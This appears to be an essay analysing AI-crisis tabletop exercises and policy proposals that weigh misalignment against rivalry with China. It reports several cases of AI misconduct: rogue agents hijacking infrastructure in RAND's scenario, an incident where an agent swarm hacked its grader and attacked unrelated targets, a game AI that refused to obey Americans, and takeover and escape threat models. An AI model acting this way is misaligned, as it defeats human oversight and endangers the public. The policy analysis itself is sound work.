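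A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched then compare notes from several sessions to find the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wanted ready in advance. This method is good for finding gaps in a government's preparations but weaker for measuring opinion, because the notes can contain far more from forceful players than from quiet ones.

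Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND chose crisis exercises because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to handle mainly through policies made in advance. They expect American policy to develop through crises instead. Rich Girven, also of RAND, says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. By his count, the team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, by the time it published its first results in October 2025.

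Crisis exercises were in use long before AGI became a subject for them. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1990s exercise on attacks through computer networks and notes that RAND had already used the "Day After" format to study the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Two Moonshots

"Two Moonshots" begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

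Players in the six sessions could not be sure of either claim. A Chinese plan to reach AGI in a year might fail, and a company that wants public money has a reason to call its product AGI. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to independently assess frontier AI at home and abroad. They also debated what was holding AI companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

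Players' disagreements about China closely matched those in the written scenarios. According to Predd and colleagues, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players in each session heard the same briefing, so the disagreement must have come from the beliefs and values they brought to it, or from how they interpreted it.

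The more strongly players believed in a first-mover advantage, the more seriously they considered measures that would help American AI companies but might destabilise relations with China. These players also wanted to move faster than the government's normal procedures allow. How much time they thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Someone who pictures AGI as a very good office worker can wait for a proper review of the company's claim, but someone who pictures an AI that rapidly improves itself may feel that a month is too long to wait.

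A player who expects a lasting first-mover advantage but doubts that anyone can control AGI has reason both to hurry and to stop. Such a player might want an understanding with Beijing, but would also have the most to lose if Beijing broke it.

The exercise can't show that players' beliefs about the threats caused their advice. Some players may have preferred a policy first and then stressed the danger that justified it. Roles may also have influenced both, since someone who has to speak for the Pentagon may talk more about China and recommend tougher measures against it as part of the job. RAND could test this by assigning the roles at random and asking players to rank the threats privately before the briefing.

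The plot may also have led players to focus on the rivalry. Its two main events are a Chinese programme and an American breakthrough, and neither is evidence that an AI has misbehaved. Players who emphasised safety raised a danger that the plot did not require them to consider, so they probably believed in it already.

### Robot Insurgency

In "Robot Insurgency", a huge cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and are taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

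RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players were a mixture of officials and analysts:

| Players | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
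| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government as principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth exercise. The third had one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior. The results therefore reflect how analysts think officials should act as much as how officials would act. Findings that hold in all four exercises are more persuasive, because one of the groups was made up entirely of current and former officials.

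#### Who did it?

In every exercise, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, ideally including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought Washington and Beijing would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks before it spread further.

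The players thought the United States could not both confront China and cooperate with it. The United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close help against an AI loose in both countries' networks. Chinese leaders who saw American forces gathering nearby might well take a request to shut down their networks as the first step of an attack. If China had in fact launched the cyberattack, cooperating would mean telling the attacker which American systems were damaged.

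Either mistake could be terrible, but one may be worse than the other. In an invented example, confronting China over something a rogue AI did causes 100 units of harm, because it might start a war. Cooperating with China when it was the attacker causes 40, and the right response causes none. Officials should then confront China only if they are more than 71% sure that it is guilty (100 ÷ 140), so a government that was 60% sure should still cooperate. If the two harms were swapped, the threshold would be 29%. Officials who agree about the evidence could therefore give opposite advice because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

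This is why players in all four exercises wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These would gain time for an investigation. But players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive action.

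The exercise makes attribution easier than it would be in reality. RAND writes both turns in advance, and in the second turn it tells the players who did it. A group that recommended mobilising against China in the first turn would not face a war in the second. In a real crisis, the first decision might determine whether cooperation was still possible by the time investigators found the culprit.

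#### A back channel and a guard against opportunists

Once they knew that an AI was responsible, players in all four exercises said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger when they had to coordinate a response. If nobody in Beijing had ever discussed the possibility, officials there would find it hard to believe a message from Washington that AI agents had escaped and China must disconnect its factories. One group also noted that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need a secure way to talk.

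The same players still worried that China or another country might take advantage of the emergency, even after learning that China was not behind the cyberattack. They asked for ways to deter aggression while the United States was busy responding to the attack. A country with failing power systems and unreliable communications is a tempting target, whatever caused the failures.

Players wanted both a back channel and deterrence, which shows that they thought some tough measures were compatible with cooperation. Washington could warn Beijing not to exploit the crisis and ask for its help in the same conversation. But the players thought deep cooperation was impossible during a mobilisation meant to preempt China. Officials who keep their military preparations clearly defensive therefore have a better chance of getting help later.

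These results fit the three-question test fairly well. RAND made loss of control the central threat in its exercise, and players favored cooperation with China, the policy that authors who fear misalignment tend to recommend. But China remained a serious secondary risk, and players wanted to spend some of their effort on it.

#### What the players wanted to do about the AI

All four groups of players wanted to attack the AI itself but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They also wanted to better understand what goals a rogue AI might have, since this one had told them nothing.

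The obvious alternative was to shut down vulnerable machines, but players doubted that the government knew which machines were most at risk or could switch them off selectively. It would need help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are foreign. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over the network. In two exercises, players worried that having so many switches could harm security and civil rights.

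In all four exercises, at least some players also wanted plans to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. This complicates the hope, held by Alexander and others, that a frightening incident would persuade governments to slow down. RAND lists seven main capabilities and five plans that players asked for, and none of them is a limit on AI development. But the players were dealing with a week-old emergency, and a government might well think differently about training more powerful models once the electricity was back on.

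### Exercises about other dangers

The two scenarios are part of a larger series, and the designers choose a different danger each time. "Cyber Surprise", which RAND published in March 2026, gives the dangerous capability to China. In "Viral Uplift", published a month later, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. RAND ran "Viral Uplift" ten times with 119 participants.

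The newest report covers 26 games about economic crises that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job very quickly. RAND concludes that economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The warning may be right, but it is unsurprising because the designers had just placed the players in an AI-driven economic crisis.

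RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior European officials playing members of a Cabinet. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The main danger in the scenario is crime. Criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. At first the officials have some influence over the model, but in the second turn an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appears, and that influence is no longer much use. The players also have to consider how much to tell potential adversaries, although neither a rival state nor a rogue AI caused the crisis.

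In July 2026, members of two House committees took part in an exercise simulating a conflict with China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The lawmakers played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The lawmakers weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

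In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent first disrupted the contractors that move supplies for the armed forces. While the American side tried to defend many systems at once, the agent shifted to unprotected AI-enabled logistics software, which forecasts demand, schedules cargo and chooses routes. It targeted the data and permissions the software relied on, so that American planners would make decisions using corrupted information.

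This attack would make the attribution problem from "Robot Insurgency" even harder. A logistics AI that sends ammunition to the wrong port because China has tampered with its data might look much like one that is misaligned. The CSIS players knew that China was the adversary, so they did not have to work out whether the cause was tampering or misalignment.

| Exercise | Organiser | Sessions | Danger chosen by the designers |
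|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | RAND | 6 | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American claim to AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | RAND | 4 | Uncontrolled AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | RAND | 10 | A pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus |
| Economic games | RAND | 26 | Economic and social disruption |
| European Cabinet exercises | RAND Europe and partners | 3 | Criminal misuse |
| Red Kraken | CSIS | 1 | Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan |

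The number of sessions is not evidence of how likely each danger is. RAND emphasised loss of control in "Robot Insurgency" because people often describe the potential harm as very large, even though it is unclear how it would come about. Many written scenarios also base their emphasis on how severe the harm could be.

### Games in which the other side can respond

In RAND's exercises nobody plays China, so the players never find out how it would respond to them. Longer games can show this, such as Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. It found that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and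 that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile.

These findings support the view that the race itself is the danger, but they are only as reliable as the game's rules. The designers decide how quickly AI improves and what happens to a team that neglects safety, so if their rules make hurrying riskier, players who hurry will have more disasters. The players' choices do provide evidence about how tempting it is to race. When people who know that racing is dangerous still race in game after game, it becomes easier to believe that governments would too. But the facilitators' impressions are a rather imprecise record of how often this happened, and players have much less to fear from losing than governments do.

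The AI Futures Project has its own exercise, which starts from the world of its first scenario, *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, explains that the exercise assumes AI develops as quickly as in the scenario but lets players look for outcomes beyond the two published endings. Someone plays the AIs, so the AIs' goals can affect the plot in ways the other players do not expect. One player recalls a game in which the American AI was willing to sabotage China's progress but would not help build stronger AI until people it trusted were running the companies. That AI doesn't fit either of the main threats very well, since it sided with America against China but refused to obey Americans.

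Results from this game depend heavily on its setup. If the AIs start with mostly good values, the players may escape a disaster they would otherwise have suffered. Much also depends on the game master, who decides on the spot whether an unexpected plan works, and on how boldly the China player acts. One participant thought the Chinese side in his game had been too timid and should have pushed for a deal early.

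These exercises aren't independent evidence for their organizers' scenarios. The AI Futures Project drew on tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, then based another exercise on *AI 2027*. AI 2040's *Plan A* also lists tabletop exercises among its influences. Exercises are a sensible way to find holes in a scenario, because players will try things the author hasn't thought of. But if the players and the author share a mistaken assumption, which might be the case with very fast self-improvement, they won't discover the mistake by playing.

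### How much the exercises can prove

"Robot Insurgency" provides four group observations rather than 50 independent opinions, because people in the same meeting influence one another. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing. If half of all similar groups would want one, the chance of all four wanting one would be 6% (0.5^4). If 80% would, the chance would be 41%. The result therefore suggests that most similar groups would want a back channel, though many might not.

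Even that calculation assumes that the four groups were typical, and RAND did not choose players at random. It began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or RAND's own experts. It chose analysts for their familiarity with AI and national security. These players are worth studying because such people may well advise a President in a real crisis, but they are probably more willing than other officials to believe that AI agents could seize factories. A Cabinet that had never considered this possibility might spend the first week blaming China for the attack.

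Some of the money for the exercises comes from people with an interest in the subject. Besides Open Philanthropy, donors to the RAND centre that produced "Robot Insurgency" include Jaan Tallinn, another prominent funder of AI safety work. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. Funding may still affect which crises are chosen for exercises.

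RAND also didn't randomly assign players to the two scenarios, which differ in much more than their central threat. "Two Moonshots" is about investment decisions under uncertainty, while "Robot Insurgency" begins with 26 deaths. If one group had been more willing to work with China than the other, it would be hard to tell whether the rogue AI, the urgency or the choice of players was responsible.

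Taking part in an exercise may change how people rank the threats. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, report that participants in RAND's exercise on information warfare took the threat far more seriously the more they learned about it and debated its implications. No comparison group spent the same time debating a different threat, so it is unclear whether the participants learned something true or talked one another into it. If the AI exercises have the same effect, lawmakers who rehearse a cyberwar with China and officials who rehearse a robot uprising will each become more worried about the threat they rehearsed.

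Sean Lawson thinks this effect has distorted American cyber policy for 30 years. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to an October 2026 Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack within six to 12 months. The companies were also hurrying to educate members of Congress. In his account, such scenarios typically treat catastrophe as inevitable and assume the public will panic, and journalists then treat the scenarios as evidence of the threat.

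Parts of "Robot Insurgency" resemble this script. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and in the first turn they focused on preventing panic. In the second, some players wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. They were speculating, because nobody in the room represented the public's actual behaviour. But Lawson's criticism applies to citing an exercise as proof of danger. It is a much weaker objection to using one to discover that the government has no way to switch off a fleet of hijacked cars, and it does not show that the danger is imaginary. The players in "Robot Insurgency" met more than a year before AISI's test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and some of what seemed far-fetched to them would seem less so now.

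RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes. Players may be able to trace the attack quickly in one version, and critical infrastructure may be better protected in another. Comparing these sessions with the originals could show whether faster attribution keeps players from confronting China by mistake, or whether they mobilise anyway as a precaution.

RAND could also test how much the choice of exercise affects beliefs by randomly assigning officials to a crisis caused by China or one caused by an AI, keeping the damage the same in both, and asking everyone to rank the threats before and after. If each group became more worried about the threat it had faced, governments would have reason to rehearse both kinds of crisis before using either to set their priorities.

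## How the ranking changes the recommendations

The threat that authors rank first most clearly affects how fast they want the United States to develop AI. Those who rank misalignment first generally want it to slow down, while those more afraid of China want it to extend its lead. The two groups agree on many other policies, though often for different reasons.

The table compares nine documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes laws that would slow down AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments on what to do when an AI escapes control. The other seven cover the main positions on misalignment, China and the race itself. *AI 2027* is not in the table because it recommends no policies. A dash means a policy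 is not among the document's main recommendations, and a question mark means the position is inferred from the document's argument.

| Document | Chip export controls | Protecting weights | Faster US development | Verified slowdown | Sabotage of rivals | Government capacity to assess AI | Crisis channel with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* | Undecided | For | Against | For | If a deal fails | For | For? |
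| MIRI's draft agreement | For, against non-members | – | Against | For | As enforcement | For | For? |
| Somani and colleagues | – | For | – | – | – | For | For? |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | For? | For? | Partly | Partly | For | For? | For |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | – | For? | Partly | – | Against | For | For? |
| Amodei's November essay | For | For? | Against | If verifiable | – | For | For |
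| *Situational Awareness* | For? | For | For | Against? | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's May scenarios | For | – | For | – | – | – | Safety talks only |
| CNAS | For | – | Partly | – | Rehearse it | For | For |

None of the three documents that put China first (the last three in the table) recommends a verified slowdown. Neither *AI 2040* nor MIRI's draft, which put misalignment first, recommends faster American development. The recommendations in the other columns follow this split much less closely.

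### Policies that suit both rankings

People who fear China want to protect model weights from Chinese hackers, while those who fear misalignment want to keep the weights from less careful developers and stop an AI from copying itself onto other servers. These aims call for somewhat different security. A company worried only about spies might put its best AI in charge of its defences, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, but that is a terrible idea if the AI is untrustworthy.

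Governments also need to know how capable AI systems are, whether they plan to speed up AI development, restrain it or negotiate about it. Players in RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise wanted to be able to assess this even though they disagreed about China. But those who put misalignment first would want different tests from those who put rival states first, since measuring how well a Chinese model can hack doesn't show what an American model's goals are.

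Some safety rules may slow a country too little to affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that outside audits and location checks for chips would set American companies back by perhaps another 1%. Such rules might even help a country. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so the country that does best may be the one that loses least to them. In an invented example, one country gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 15. Its total benefits, after subtracting accident losses, overtake the first country's in the seventh year.

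This gives people who fear China a reason to spend money on safety even if they doubt that AI could take over. But Jackson's argument is about accidents that a country survives, and someone who expects a takeover would want much more than resilience.

Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common way to recognise a loss of control, and that AI companies' safety frameworks lacked clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The team recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that governments track computing power, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents. It advises developers to rehearse escalating warnings and to prepare containment measures that work quickly, because containment may fail once an AI controls significant resources.

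A government could do almost all of this without deciding how much to fear China. Coordinating with other countries would probably be the hardest part, because details that help China contain a rogue AI could also help it copy or attack an American system.

### Slowing down at home and abroad

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much a government might have to give up if it put misalignment first. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover even some models that are now old. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

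The coalition would also restrict research. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After ten years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 operations using about 1/59,000 of the computation (3^10 = 59,049), and inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people are likely to have the skills to do the restricted research.

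Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then possibly efforts to disrupt their AI projects. The halt might last decades. One condition for lifting it could be years of success in solving alignment problems.

Someone whose main fear is China could object that Beijing might cheat on the halt, or might gain by catching up before it. MIRI's team relies on verification to answer the first objection, and answers the second by arguing that racing is also likely to concentrate power, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A reader who trusted American institutions might still prefer the race.

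The AI Futures Project proposes a less drastic start. In August 2026, a few weeks after publishing *AI 2040*, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested regulating American companies first and then trying to extend the rules abroad. It offers four options:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models.
- They spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all of that research.
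- They do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a limit.

For the last option, the AI Futures Project gives an illustration in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If that were possible, someone who feared China most could also support the regulation, because the United States would give up only as much of its lead as it could spare. The two rankings would lead to conflicting recommendations once slowing down any further meant falling behind.

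How soon that happens depends partly on how much China copies. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Anthropic supports this argument in its May paper by attributing much of China's success in keeping up to copying, but it uses the point only to argue for stricter controls. A rule requiring companies to publish safety research could instead speed China up, because Chinese companies could read any useful results.

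### Export controls for three different purposes

The United States first imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, according to the Cairo Review. Anthropic still defends them mainly as a way to preserve the American lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

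People who fear misalignment have reasons both to support and to oppose export controls. In *AI 2027*, America's large share of chips lets OpenBrain recover from its pause, which is a reason to support them. But controls may make China less willing to sign a deal. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's policy wish list as including "enforcing or repealing export controls".

Suppose the risk of losing control of AI is 30% if rival states race and 10% if they reach a deal. Without chip controls, the chance of a deal is 40% and the overall risk is 22%. With controls, the chance of a deal falls to 20% and the overall risk rises to 26%. The controls would make AI safer only if the longer lead they provide reduced the risk from racing to below 25%. Someone who already thinks a deal is impossible can ignore the controls' effect on its likelihood.

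Friedman doubts that any deal could satisfy both governments. Washington would probably reject terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept permanent second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chip controls could serve as such a threat, but only if Washington were willing to relax them once China agreed to a deal.

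So two authors who both support the controls today might disagree once Beijing offered something in return for lifting them. Under MIRI's draft, China could escape the controls by joining the coalition. Anthropic's May paper aims to lock in a lead and gives no conditions for lifting them. Amodei wants to coordinate on safety while keeping the controls, which may be difficult if China most wants to negotiate about them.

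Other disagreements about chips have little to do with misalignment. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a dispute between two groups that both want America to stay ahead. One group wants to keep American technology away from rivals. The other wants to sell it everywhere so that it becomes the global standard, and thinks strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing products.

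### What should OpenBrain's committee do?

In *AI 2027*, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which looks suspicious, when DeepCent is only two months behind. Kokotajlo's team prefers slowing down to racing. The other documents in the table were not written about this vote, so the advice below is an inference from them.

MIRI's draft implies that the United States should shelve Agent-4 and immediately try to negotiate a halt, because China has joined the international calls for a pause. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, OpenBrain could not use Agent-4 for AI research until about June 2028. DeepCent would probably overtake OpenBrain by then unless China adopted a similar rule or depended heavily on copying.

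Amodei's November essay also implies holding Agent-4 back, because he wants the government to be able to stop dangerous training runs and proposes a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor. That wait would use up at least nearly all of OpenBrain's lead. Amodei also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so his principles conflict here unless China can be slowed too.

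Anthropic's May paper gives no advice about a suspicious model. It suggests Washington should have enforced chip controls years earlier to give the committee 12 to 24 months to spare. Aschenbrenner's argument points towards a government takeover of the project and much tighter security, but with such a short lead, it could support either vote. CNAS's recommendations imply talking to Beijing while considering whether to interfere with DeepCent.

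Authors who blame the race would look at how China might react. MAIM's supporters would probably want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 for research, since they expect rivals to attack AI that improves itself without people. Mazarr would advise the United States not to attack DeepCent and to protect American infrastructure in case the crisis got worse. These measures would do little about Agent-4, which is already inside OpenBrain.

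Somani and colleagues' advice would have been most useful before the vote. If OpenBrain and the government had already agreed on what evidence should trigger containment, ten people would not have had to decide while a rival was catching up. OpenBrain would have isolated Agent-4 and reported the incident, whatever the committee thought of China.

Everyone might accept a short investigation. In the slowdown ending, copies of Agent-4 contradict one another once they can no longer communicate. Two weeks of questioning would use up about a quarter of the two-month lead and might show whether there was anything to fear. If the results were inconclusive, the original disagreement would return.

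### Anthropic in May and November

Anthropic's advice changed a good deal during 2026. Its May scenarios contain no measures to restrain American companies, but in September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down.

The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic had predicted this in May, but had described it as a source of American advantage. By September, Amodei was worried that the same process could outrun people's ability to control AI.

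Amodei's second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. The incident is closer to the collusion in RAND's "AGI Coup" than the Mythos 5 case was, though the agents seem to have been pursuing a good grade rather than political power. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

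Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the most capable models. In the second part of his commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains that companies would have to assess models they use only internally, and that the government could block a training run even before anyone planned to release the model. Amodei would rather stop models that reach dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards than cap computing power for research, because stopping only those models rewards companies for making models safer.

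Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve future ones. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's first commentary.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months, within the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But companies could keep doing research with older models during each wait, so the actual delay would be shorter.

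Most of the November proposals address AI that escapes control or that people misuse, so by the third question the central threat is no longer China. Concern about China still limits what Amodei proposes. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and he continues to support export controls. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in how the September essay treats the two dangers. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amodei's answer may be that careful companies probably can control it, which MIRI doubts.

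### Does the ranking really drive the advice?

Anthropic's change suggests that the ranking of threats at least partly shapes the recommendations, since Amodei cites new evidence about misalignment and draws conclusions about the pace of AI. But the documents also had different purposes. The May paper contributed to the debate on export controls, while the autumn essays were about the AI industry, so someone who feared both threats equally could have written all three.

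Authors who share a ranking can still make different recommendations for other reasons. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both put misalignment first but disagree about a halt, because they differ on how long alignment will take and how long a treaty could last. Recommendations also depend on how much authors trust verification. MIRI's team thinks governments could find and monitor chips well enough to make a halt work, while Amodei stresses how hard it would be to verify that an authoritarian government was complying.

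Timing can change the advice even when the ranking stays the same. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He now thinks extra time would be valuable. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could fear misalignment most and still oppose a pause today.

Belief in a first-mover advantage has a similar effect among people who rank China as the top threat. Aschenbrenner, who expects a short lead to be decisive, wants a government project. Stokes, in the CNAS report, is more doubtful and would balance short-term and long-term investments. Anthropic takes a position between theirs in its May paper. It denies that the competition has a finish line but expects an early lead to reinforce itself.

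Institutional interests are harder to rule out. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic called for a slower pace while it was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Limits on Chinese access to chips and American models would also restrain some of its competitors. But a company's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and Anthropic gives something up by waiting before it uses its best model for research. Other companies' support is only weak evidence that the proposals are neutral, because those companies may also expect to benefit. Laws that outside evaluators enforced equally on every company would be easier to trust than a pace the companies set.

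The ranking is a good guide to whether an author wants America to speed up or slow down, but how far the author would go depends more on timing, verification and how difficult alignment seems.

### Where governments stand

So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed mainly on policies that suit both rankings. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same agreement and said the next round was due in November.

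All four groups in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise wanted a back channel of this kind. Its value will depend on what the two governments count as an incident. Without an agreed definition, officials may hesitate to report an AI that has behaved strangely but done little damage, which is when a warning would be most useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification methods. That would keep a slowdown possible without committing either country to one.

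Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

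Rivals can easily agree on human control because the principle doesn't specify which humans should have it. It addresses the fear of a rogue AI, but not the fear of a hostile government with an obedient AI. Trump has also been less consistent than Xi about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, even as his government set up the channel with China. Within the US, Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators.

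Britain has made loss of control more central. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact may be easier for both Washington and Beijing to sign because none of these topics concerns who leads in AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, the reverse of the order the AI Futures Project now recommends for the United States.
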